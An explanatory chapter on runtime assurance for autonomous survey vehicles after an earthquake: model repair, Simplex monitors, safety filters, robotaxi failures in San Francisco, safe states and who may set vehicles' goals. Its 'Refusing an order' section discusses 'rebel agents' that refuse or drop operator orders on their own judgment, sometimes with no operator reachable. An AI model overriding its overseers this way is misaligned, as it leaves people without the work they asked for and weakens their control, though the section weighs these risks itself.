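Designers usually complete such proofs before the vehicle leaves, using a model that may no longer be accurate after an earthquake. SAVE, the program that adapts an uncrewed ship's controller to changed probabilities, updates its model and checks it again during the mission.

Before the ship leaves, engineers record how often each listed situation leads to each of the others or to a failure. These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next situation depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of failure from each starting situation.

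Vázquez and colleagues require that, over the next 50 situations, the chance that the ship has too little time to avoid a collision be below 0.99 and the chance of a near-collision be below 0.95. During the mission, SAVE updates the probabilities from what the ship encounters and recalculates both chances. If either requirement fails, SAVE scores each situation by how far its chance of failure exceeds the limit. It then removes every transition out of the situation with the worst score, so that in the model a ship that enters that situation never leaves it. It repeats this until both requirements hold or it reaches a maximum number of removals, which was four in the tests.

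Suppose a ship in open water has a 20 percent chance of a close encounter at each step. Half of the close encounters lead to a near-collision, and the rest return the ship to open water. Starting from open water, the chance of a near-collision within 50 steps is about 99 percent, so the second requirement fails. If SAVE removes the transitions out of "close encounter", the chance of a near-collision falls to zero, because a ship that enters a close encounter stays there.

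Removing the transitions represents the real ship making a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the ship can stop in that situation and is safe once it has. This assumption may be reasonable for a ship in open water, but it is a poor one for a ground vehicle on the only road to a hospital.

SAVE repaired 14 of the 20 test variants, some of which were severe. In three of the ten variants the paper lists individually, the worst score was 0.04999, which means a near-collision within 50 situations was 99.999 percent likely. SAVE repaired one of those three.

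To see how loose the 95 percent limit is, suppose the risk is the same in every situation. A chance of 5.8 percent each time then gives 95 percent over 50 situations:

1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A ship could therefore meet the requirement and still have a near-collision about once in every 17 situations. To keep the chance of a near-collision over 50 situations below 1 percent, the risk in each one would have to be about 0.02 percent. The tests show that the method works for adapting a controller, but not that it can make a ship safe.

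In these tests, the researchers created surprises by randomly changing the model's probabilities directly, so the tests did not measure how long SAVE would take to learn such changes from experience. Suppose an earthquake raises the chance of failure in a certain situation to 5 percent. After meeting that situation 20 times, the vehicle would still have a 36 percent chance of having seen no failure, so its updated model might not show the danger.

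SAVE also needs a short list of situations, because if any situation can follow any other, the number of possible transitions is the square of the number of situations. A million situations in the town would give a trillion transitions.

### A fixed vocabulary

Each of these proofs covers every run its model can describe, including runs with goals nobody chose in advance or combinations of events nobody considered, as long as the model has terms for them. A drone whose model has no term for sound can therefore drown out voices under the rubble and still satisfy every formula. Adding newly observed behaviour to the assumptions, replanning or removing dangerous situations would not help, because all three use only the terms the model already has.

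Zudaire and colleagues come closest to an exception, because their quadcopter received new terms in flight. Its original mission had no term for a red object. The researchers wrote a detector, uploaded it while the aircraft was patrolling, and synthesised a controller that used it.

People can also express a new requirement in terms the model already contains. An operator who learns that rescuers have called for silence can draw a no-fly zone around the building and synthesise a new controller, which keeps the drone's noise away from the rescuers even though its model doesn't represent sound. But the operator needs a working radio link to send the controller to the drone.

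## Runtime monitors, fallback actions and safe states

The software that chooses a vehicle's goals is often too complicated to prove much about, but designers can add protection that works during the mission. A runtime monitor checks the vehicle's condition or its proposed actions, and when it finds a problem it triggers a fallback, a simpler action that engineers have verified more thoroughly. The ground vehicle, for example, might brake to a stop. A fallback helps only if the monitor triggers it early enough and it leaves the vehicle somewhere safe. Experience with robotaxis shows that neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe.

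### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that they could upgrade control software without endangering the machine. It combines an advanced, unverified controller that performs well, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that switches between them. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) state that the advanced controller may stay in charge only while the simple one is still guaranteed to be able to recover the system. The decision module must therefore switch before the system is in actual danger.

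Suppose the ground vehicle must stop at least m metres from people. It drives at speed v and brakes at a rate a, and the monitor checks every Δ seconds. The advanced controller may continue only if the distance d to the nearest person satisfies

d ≥ m + vΔ + v²/(2a).

The second term is the distance the vehicle covers before the next check, and the third is its braking distance. With a limit of 10 metres, a speed of 2 metres per second, two checks per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the fallback must take over when d falls below 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 metres. On loose brick, braking might be only half as strong, which would raise the threshold to 15 metres. A monitor that still used 13 metres could let the vehicle stop only 8 metres from somebody.

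Some monitors predict the vehicle's path instead of using a formula like this. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) proves that if braking is the fallback, the prediction must cover more time than the vehicle needs to stop. In this example, the vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop on tarmac and 4 seconds on brick.

The formula assumes that the person stands still. If somebody walks up to the stopped vehicle, the distance falls below 10 metres and braking cannot prevent it. Designers therefore have to word the constraint so that the fallback can satisfy it, for instance as "never drive to within 10 metres of a person".

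For more complicated motion, engineers calculate the fallback's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is sure to bring the vehicle back under control. The monitor switches too late if they overestimate this region, and the fallback interrupts the vehicle unnecessarily if they underestimate it. Jäger and colleagues reduce unnecessary interruptions by calculating many small regions for different operating conditions before the mission, then combining the ones that apply as the robot drives. They also let the decision module choose among several fallback controllers. In tests that included a real wheeled robot, the system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it kept a controller trained by imitation within bounds. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

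The two controllers can also be combined with a safety filter or by blending. A safety filter changes the proposed action as little as it can, but near the boundary of the safe region it may switch on and off many times a second, which wears out motors. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses blending for an F-16 jet. Well inside the safe region, the pilot's or AI's commands pass through, and at the boundary the backup controller has full control. Jäger and colleagues warn that blended commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a heap of rubble and the other steers right, the average of their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

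Simplex suits a vehicle that changes its goals, because the fallback does not depend on the goal. Engineers can verify the braking and the switch once, whatever destinations the goal-reasoning program later chooses. But the protection covers only the constraints that the monitor checks.

The advanced controller and the fallback may also fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that the safety case must examine everything they share, including sensors, power, processors and timing. Suppose the advanced controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the fallback fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, they coincide once in a million hours. But if 5 percent of the dangerous errors come from dust on a camera that the fallback also needs, both fail about once in 20,000 hours, 50 times as often.

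### Looking beyond the next step

Sifakis objects that filters and shields give "only local protection". A filter can block an action that leads directly to danger, but a series of permitted actions, together with events outside the vehicle's control, can still end in a dangerous state. He concludes that protection must be part of the vehicle's planning.

Suppose a drone can fly for 1,200 seconds at 10 metres per second. A filter that only forbids running out of charge within the next second would approve every step of a flight away from the base for nearly 20 minutes, leaving the drone about 12 km out without enough charge to return.

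*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter based on what control engineers call a controlled-invariant set. This set contains no failure states, and from each state in it the vehicle has at least one action whose every possible outcome is also in the set. The filter allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the set, so a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it, whatever the advanced controller proposes. Outside the largest such set, no controller could guarantee safety anyway.

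For the drone, the set contains the states with enough charge to fly home and land. If landing takes 60 seconds and the return flight takes as long as the flight out, the filter turns the drone back after 570 seconds (2 × 570 + 60 = 1,200), when it is 5.7 km from the base.

Oh and colleagues also proved that learning software can, in the long run, perform as well as the best possible safe controller when its actions pass through a filter built on the largest safe set.

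Computing the whole set is often impractical. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes predictive safety filters, which instead check that each proposed action leaves a backup path to a small, well-understood safe set. The filter therefore does some planning, which provides much of what Sifakis asks for. His objection holds for filters that look only one step ahead, but not for filters that always keep a backup path available.

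Earthquakes are a problem for this reply too. Oh and colleagues assume that the rules by which the world changes stay the same, that the filter receives the true state, and that a safe set exists. The set has to allow for every outcome in the model, however unlikely. If an aftershock could drop masonry on any street in the town, no street is in the set, and if the base is also at risk, the set is empty. The designers then have to either leave the least likely events out of the model or accept a small probability of harm instead of a guarantee.

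### Monitoring the mission

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail its mission by skipping a site or using up its battery. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that checks for this as well. They write the mission as

φ = (C, G, R, T),

where C is the set of checkpoints the vehicle must visit, G is the region where it must finish, R is the set of restricted regions and T is the remaining budget of fuel. For the airport survey, C would be the airport and the two offices, G the base, R the places the vehicle must keep out of, and T the charge in the battery.

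The monitor uses two sets of states. Sₚ contains the states in which the vehicle is driving safely, meaning that it is far enough from other vehicles in distance and time and far enough from the edge of the road. Sₘ contains the states from which it can still complete the mission. States in both sets are admissible. When the planner proposes a command, the monitor predicts the next H states of the vehicle and its progress, and it rejects the command if any of them falls outside

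A = Sₚ ∩ Sₘ.

After a rejection, the vehicle stays in its lane and slows down.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in a driving simulator by injecting faults into the planner's commands. Some faults made the vehicle skip a checkpoint, others sent it into a restricted region, and others wasted so much time that it could not finish. They ran each method 108 times:

| What the monitor checked | Missions completed | Runs that entered a restricted region | Average fallbacks per run |
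|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Driving safety, with a Simplex fallback | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Driving safety, predicted ahead | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| The mission's current state | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and the mission, predicted ahead | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The margins of error are about 9 percentage points, so only the last row clearly differs from the first. The two monitors that checked only driving safety detected no mission faults. The monitor that checked only the mission's current state detected many, but usually too late to save the mission. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a trained neural network gave the commands, and the full monitor raised the success rate from 28 to 75 percent.

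The monitor again had to look far enough ahead. Success was 52 percent when it predicted one step ahead, 54 percent with two and 72 percent with four, and more steps added almost nothing. A longer look-ahead might also make the monitor reject more feasible commands. On runs without injected faults, it wrongly rejected 1 percent of feasible commands at one step, 8 percent at four, 11 percent at six and 2 percent at eight. The drop at eight steps is hard to explain unless the test was small, and the success rates on these fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, as they would be with six runs per setting.

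The failures are more worrying for a safety case than the 73 percent suggests. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs in which the mission failed despite the full monitor. The fallback had activated in all 30 but was not enough. In 24, more than a fifth of the 108 runs, the vehicle broke its driving-safety limits. Most failures happened in dense traffic, where slowing down in lane may not keep the vehicle clear of others. The researchers conclude that their vehicle needs stronger recovery. In Simplex terms, nobody had shown that the fallback could succeed from the states in which the monitor triggered it.

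The test also favoured the monitor, because the injected faults were of the three kinds it checks for. The fuel budget matters because it limits how long the vehicle can put off its mission. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that a filter can keep a mission achievable forever without the vehicle ever achieving it. For example, a ground vehicle that circles the base all day can still survey the airport at any moment, so a monitor without a deadline would never trigger. If every task has a time limit, keeping the mission achievable does ensure that the vehicle completes it.

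### When the mission changes

Tsai and Hariri's monitor treats the mission as fixed, which is a problem when a vehicle has good reason to change its goals. Suppose the bridge to the airport collapses, and the goal-reasoning program drops the airport and has the vehicle survey the offices instead. The monitor can't distinguish this from a faulty planner skipping a checkpoint, so it would reject the command.

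Worse, once the original mission is impossible, no state is admissible and the monitor rejects every command. Even a short delay can cause this. Suppose surveying the airport takes five hours, each of the two offices takes two, and the battery lasts nine and a half. If rubble delays the vehicle by an hour, the full mission needs ten hours. A command to survey the airport and only one office would be sensible, but the monitor would reject it, and the vehicle would continue slowly in fallback until its battery ran out.

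Letting the goal-reasoning program rewrite the mission at any time would remove this problem, but it would also remove most of the monitor's value. A planner that skipped the airport by mistake or headed into a restricted region could delete that airport or region from C and pass every check.

The restricted regions and the battery reserve are safety constraints, which the program must not be able to loosen. The program can be allowed to add a checkpoint, such as a place with radio contact from which to report the bridge, because the monitor can test whether the longer mission is still feasible. Dropping a checkpoint is harder to control because it makes the rest of the mission easier, so the feasibility check will never reject it. A faulty program could therefore drop all three sites and go home, which is wasteful but seldom dangerous. The monitor could allow the program to drop a checkpoint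 if it records a reason that the monitor can test independently, such as a position and picture showing that the bridge is down.

The monitor needs its own evidence for this test, such as a laser scan of the gap where the bridge was. If it uses the same road-damage labels as the planner, it will not detect planning mistakes caused by errors in those labels.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

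Tsai and Hariri's fallback slows the vehicle, and many others stop it, on the premise that a stationary vehicle can do little harm. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day.

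When traffic signals were dark, a Waymo car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited at the junction until somebody answered. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says that some signals went dark around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above usual and answers slowed. Cars stood at dark junctions on streets that were already congested. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

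Queues like this can grow suddenly. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. They would keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 150 the backlog would grow by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars would be waiting and each new request would take more than four minutes to reach an assistant, during which the stopped car could block a junction.

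Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that experts suspected another cause, the blackout's disruption of the mobile phone networks that the cars use to reach the assistants. Waymo's accounts mention only the backlog. In either case, the blackout caused the cars to need help and also delayed that help.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three stopped Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

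The number of stalled cars is still not entirely clear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to give it at a conference with the regulator on January 9, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo reported in a filing 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary traffic. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so at most 829 can have stalled, some of them several times. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to count stops as cars.

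After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, someone had to come and move it. A monitor that counted only collisions would not have recorded any of these stops.

At a hearing held by San Francisco's supervisors on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologised and agreed that emergency crews should not have to remove its cars. It declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many cars there were per remote assistant, or when it would have more assistants. The supervisors asked the company and the city's agencies to work with SFCTA on plans for communicating in major emergencies.

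By then Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and staff could mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At the hearing, the company also described more training for its emergency line staff and a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

These changes address dark signals, but cars kept getting stuck for other reasons. On July 4, dozens of Waymos were stranded in traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). They had drained their batteries while idling and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). The mayor then asked the state for standards on how robotaxis should behave in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco,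 *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

One car can sensibly wait a minute at a dark junction, but hundreds of cars doing the same will block streets. Sifakis argues more generally that autonomous agents can deadlock as a group even when each meets its own safety requirements, so designers have to look for such problems in the system as a whole. Two survey vehicles are a small group, but they may share one operator and one poor radio link, and both will need help after the same aftershock.

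"Ask and wait" also needs a time limit. If nobody has answered the ground vehicle after, say, two minutes, it should do something that does not depend on an answer, such as backing out of the junction to a place where it blocks nobody. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure, and Philip Koopman says regulators should require proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake.

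### The Cruise collision

Two years earlier in the same city, a robotaxi caused harm because it did not wait. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw them into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

The Cruise car was moving at 18.6 mph when it hit the pedestrian, and its front wheel ran over them. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the pedestrian underneath, and dragged them about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

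The pedestrian's body made one of the wheels slip, and the car's software classified this as a fault in the car's ability to move and stopped it. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff had a live picture within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which a standard vocabulary for automated driving defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. It is usually low at the side of an empty road, but in this case the manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk made the injuries much worse.

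Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software because, according to the NHTSA recall notice, moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if it blocks the road, and says it should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath it. He suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise for blocking traffic may have encouraged its designers to get cars off the road quickly.

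The cars should have cleared the junctions sooner during the blackout, and the Cruise car should have stayed where it was after the collision. A vehicle with only one fallback action would get one of these cases wrong. It needs at least two, and a way to choose between them that still works when it has misread the scene. Cruise's software chose to pull over because it had misclassified the crash. A more cautious rule would treat any impact as a possible run-over until evidence ruled that out.

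The survey vehicles may have no remote staff to wait for. After an impact, the ground vehicle could stay still, sound an alarm to attract people nearby, and move again only when someone there presses a release button. This could leave it blocking a street for a long time, but the designers can make that less likely by having it drive slowly near people.

### What a safe state requires

A safe state is an acceptably low-risk condition that the vehicle can reach and hold. A robotaxi stopped at the kerb usually has firm ground beneath it, other lanes for traffic to use, a charged battery and a crew to collect it. After an earthquake, any of these may be missing, so the designers have to check for each one.

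The vehicle should stop where the next aftershock will not move it or cause anything to fall on it. Poor choices include a street beside a cracked four-storey office, a bridge approach, a steep bank and a low road that a burst water main could flood. A safe spot can become unsafe in an hour, so the vehicle has to keep checking after it has stopped.

A stopped vehicle must keep the route clear for emergency vehicles. If a vehicle 1.5 metres wide stops at the edge of a 4-metre street, it leaves 2.5 metres, which is about the width of a fire engine and allows no clearance. The vehicle therefore cannot stop safely in such a street and must go on to a yard or a wider road. It cannot rely on the map to judge this, because rubble may have narrowed the street or blocked every other route to a hospital.

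A stopped vehicle still needs power, as the cars stranded on July 4 showed. Suppose the ground vehicle's computer and sensors draw 60 watts while it stands still, and help may take 12 hours. It needs 720 watt-hours to wait that long. If it sleeps on 2 watts and wakes for one minute in every ten, its average draw is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8 watts, and it needs only about 94 watt-hours. But a sleeping vehicle may take up to nine minutes to notice an ambulance behind it, so it should sleep only when it is off the road.

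People must be able to find the vehicle without its normal radio link, for instance with a beacon, a light or a meeting point the team agreed on beforehand. They must also be able to move it. Rescuers in the blackout spent up to 53 minutes trying to reach the company that could tell them how. A survey vehicle should carry instructions on its side and a lever that lets people push it out of the way.

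Places that meet all four conditions may be scarce. The switching condition from Simplex applies to them too, so the vehicle must be able to reach at least one at every moment, and preferably two. If each has a 10 percent chance of being unusable when the vehicle arrives, a vehicle with one refuge is stranded 10 percent of the time and a vehicle with two only 1 percent, provided that the same aftershock does not ruin both.

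Some experimental evidence supports keeping several options open. In *Trajectory Planning for Mission Survivability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zeng, Idris and Clarke (2021) measured how often a simulated aircraft either completed its mission or landed safely at another site. When most of the disturbances were unknown, the aircraft did best if it chose the path that left it the most feasible routes.

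Each new goal changes which refuges are within reach. If the second office is at the end of a narrow street with nowhere to pull off, the goal-reasoning program should have to find a refuge there before it adopts that survey as its goal. The monitor can enforce this the same way it enforces a battery reserve, without evaluating whether the new goal is good.

### Aircraft and underwater vehicles

An aircraft must land to reach a safe state, whereas a car can brake to a halt. A drone can hover before it lands, but only as a pause, because hovering uses up its battery and makes noise. People can also move while it descends. A drone that comes down from 60 metres at 2 metres per second takes 30 seconds, and in that time a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 metres. To be sure of landing at least 10 metres from anyone, the drone would need 55 metres of empty ground in every direction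 when it starts to descend, which few places in a damaged town offer.

The alternative is to make the landing reversible. The drone checks the ground as it descends and keeps enough charge to climb again and fly to a second site. If the drone in the battery example reserves another 120 seconds for one aborted landing, it has to turn back after 510 seconds instead of 570, and its range falls from 5.7 km to 5.1 km. Once the drone has used that reserve, the monitor must stop treating the second site as available.

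Underwater vehicles have an easier fallback in one respect, because designers often make them slightly buoyant. If the motor stops, the vehicle floats to the surface, where it can get a satellite fix and call for help even if its battery is nearly flat. But the surface may be the most dangerous place for the vehicle when ships are passing, and under ice the vehicle may not be able to reach it. A vehicle that waits on the seabed avoids ships, but radio and satellite signals hardly penetrate seawater, so it needs an acoustic beacon and a battery that lasts until a search boat comes within range.

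## Who may change the vehicle's goals

A fallback keeps a vehicle safe for a while, but someone still has to decide what it does next. Before the airport survey begins, the designers and the relief authority must agree on who may set the vehicles' goals, who may veto them, and what the vehicles may decide when nobody responds.

Different people can hold the power to set a drone's goals and the power to veto them. The relief authority's operator sets the goals. A rescuer beside a collapsed building should be able to send the drone away, but does not need the power to send it to the airport. More people can safely hold a veto than set goals, because a mistaken veto usually causes a delay, while a mistaken goal can put a drone above a crowd.

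Rules for robotaxis already divide authority in a similar way. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or advice and can supply "revised goals and/or tasks". A car that gets a new goal from an assistant still drives itself, so it remains responsible for not hitting anyone.

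Aha's vehicles also have some authority. A vehicle that lacks the fuel to carry out its command can land or return to refuel without approval.

### Approval, veto and report

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level five, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level six, it announces an action early enough for a person to stop it. At level seven, it acts and then reports what it did.

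A scheme for the airport survey could use all three, along with a list of changes that are never allowed:

| Change | When the operator can be reached | When nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey an office before the airport | Make the change, then report it | Make the change and report it later |
| Postpone the airport because the bridge is down | Send the evidence and allow two minutes for a veto | Postpone it |
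| Enter a building | Ask first | Stay outside |
| Hover as a radio relay, which nobody assigned | Ask first | Do not start |
| Go to a refuge because the battery is low | Go, then report | Go |
| Loosen a safety constraint | Never | Never |

The last column matters most in a disaster. If the radio fails, the vehicle cannot make changes that need approval, but it can make those that are only open to veto, because no one can stop it. Designers should therefore choose the rule for each change by asking what should happen if no answer comes. If the drone must not hover over the rescue site without a person's agreement, a two-minute veto period is the wrong rule, however attentive the operator is expected to be.

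The vehicle only needs to report that it has reordered the sites, because the operator can usually reverse the change. Entering a damaged office needs more than a report, since the vehicle may get stuck or bring something down on a person inside. The new order must still leave enough charge for the remaining sites, keep a refuge within reach, and meet any deadline the operator has set for a site.

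Small changes can also add up to a change that nobody would have approved. If the ground vehicle may postpone any site without approval, it can postpone all three and spend the day parked. The operator could allow it one postponement and require approval for any more.

Asking for approval takes time. If the ground vehicle makes 12 requests on a nine-hour mission and waits 15 minutes for each answer, it spends three hours waiting. The operator can avoid some of this delay by approving changes in advance, subject to conditions. For example, the vehicle might have permission to enter the second office if the doors are open, its sensors have detected no aftershock for an hour and the radio link reaches inside. The vehicle must be able to check every condition itself. The permission should also expire, because the operator based it on what was known that morning.

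People nearby can also change a vehicle's goal without giving an order. The Naval Research Laboratory developed the Autonomous Squad Member, a program that controls a simulated ground vehicle travelling with a squad. It works out its teammates' goals from what they do and say. If they stop patrolling and retreat, it infers that they have seen a threat and retreats too. A survey drone could likewise move away when rescuers run from a building. It should not follow them when they run into one, because the rescuers may have accepted a risk for themselves that nobody has accepted for the people below the drone.

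### Refusing an order

An operator may give an order that the vehicle can detect is a mistake. Researchers call a program that can object to or reject an assigned goal a "rebel agent". The main argument for building one is that the vehicle may have information the operator lacks, and that this information may require immediate action that conflicts with the order. The program might also determine that the vehicle is unsuited to the task, as when an operator sends a wide vehicle down a narrow alley.

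Researchers have suggested other grounds for refusal, including a conflict with a built-in model of conscience. A survey vehicle's conscience would be easier to inspect and test if designers wrote it as safety constraints.

Suppose the operator orders the ground vehicle across the bridge to the airport, and the camera reports "damaged". With the same camera as before and the same 10 percent chance of damage before the report, the chance that the bridge is damaged is

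(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%.

The relief authority's limit is 1 percent, so the vehicle should refuse to cross. The bridge will turn out to be sound in more than a third of such cases, but refusing is still the right decision given the evidence the vehicle has at the time.

The operator may also have information that the vehicle lacks. If an engineer inspected the bridge an hour ago and put the chance of damage at 1 percent, the same camera report raises it only to about 14 percent. That is still too high for a crossing, but it makes a second look with another sensor worthwhile. Without the engineer's estimate, the vehicle might have given up on reaching the airport. A program that refuses a goal should therefore offer an alternative along with its explanation, and ask the operator why they want the original goal.

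The objection to letting a vehicle refuse orders is that it can refuse wrongly. Suppose the ground vehicle is on the runway, a relief flight is approaching, and the operator orders the vehicle off. If its software has mislabelled the intact access road as destroyed, the vehicle may refuse to move, whereas a vehicle that could not refuse would drive away on that road. The image-reading system in the May 2026 drone exercise often made this kind of error.

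One reply is to let the vehicle refuse an order only to reduce risk. It could decline to cross a bridge or enter a building, but it could not replace the order with a riskier goal of its own. This rule covers many cases but fails in the runway example, where the vehicle would rate staying put as cautious even though it is the most dangerous option. Designers could require the vehicle to obey orders to stop or leave unless obeying would break a safety constraint. The vehicle would then move slowly along the access road to test it, instead of refusing because of a label.

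California's rules contain two limited versions of this reply. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires driverless cars to obey traffic law except where departing from it makes their occupants or other road users safer. For heavy trucks with nobody aboard, remote staff must follow any detour that first responders order. If the detour conflicts with limits on the truck's height, length or weight, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while somebody assesses whether it can take the route safely, so the truck waits rather than choosing another destination.

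Another reply is that the vehicle must explain its refusal. An explanation is most useful if it includes the evidence. If the vehicle reports only "bridge unsafe", the operator has to guess whether it is right. A camera image might show that the supposed crack is dust on the lens. The Squad Member's interface shows the operator the vehicle's current goal, the reasons for choosing it and the vehicle's predictions, such as how much fuel will remain.

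The vehicle can also let an operator overrule it, but this needs a limit, since a safety constraint that any operator can cancel in a hurry gives little protection. The operator could be free to risk the vehicle, which belongs to the relief authority, but not people near it. If the operator saw the picture and repeated an order to cross an empty bridge that might not hold, the vehicle would then obey, but it would refuse to cross while people were sheltering underneath.

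Each refusal also affects how operators respond to later ones. A well-founded refusal may lead them to trust the vehicle more, but an operator who has overruled ten mistaken refusals will probably overrule the eleventh without reading it.

The vehicle can explain a refusal, and be overruled, only while it is in contact with the operator. Suppose the operator ordered the survey of the second office before departure, and the vehicle finds a reason to refuse after the radio has failed. Nobody can check that reason at the time, so the vehicle is dropping a goal on its own authority. The right-hand column of the table should govern that decision, and the vehicle should keep the evidence for whoever reviews the mission.

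### Emergency orders to driverless fleets

Public authorities can also change a vehicle's goals. California's rules on this are the most detailed of the American measures of 2026. A 2024 law, AB 1777, created the "emergency geofencing message", an instruction for autonomous vehicles to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. Under the statute as reproduced by FindLaw, an official can identify the area by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means. Dispatchers, police officers and first responders may send these messages.

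The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed regulations on April 28, 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert. They apply to highly automated vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds. Before deploying such vehicles, a manufacturer must certify that:

- remote staff who are aware of the vehicle's situation answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds
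- an official near the vehicle can reach those staff within 30 seconds through a voice link
- the staff can immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving a geofencing message

The company must issue its instruction within two minutes, but that limit does not apply to the cars' departure. An earlier draft, shown in the marked-up text from California DMV (2026), would have barred autonomous vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that closed it allowed travel to resume. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*).

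The department's announcement is stricter than the adopted wording. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that vehicles inside a closed area must leave, that no more may enter, and that violations can lead to restriction or suspension of a company's permit. The difference would matter if a company sent its instruction on time but its cars stayed in the area.

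A vehicle can also get in the way within two minutes. A survey drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 1.2 km in that time. If the California rule applied to the drone, an official who needed the airspace clear for a helicopter would have to send the message well before the helicopter arrived.

The department can also act against a whole fleet. It may restrict a permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that severe injury is substantially likely before anyone could finish investigating. It used that phrase in November when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order ruled out every goal that required a freeway, without choosing a goal for any car.

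IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that another law, SB 1246, sets fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, and adds requirements for remote drivers and local support from 2028. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, the department has until July 1, 2028 to set guidelines for how quickly local technicians should reach a vehicle when officials ask for them. A technician could then move a car that nobody can recover remotely.

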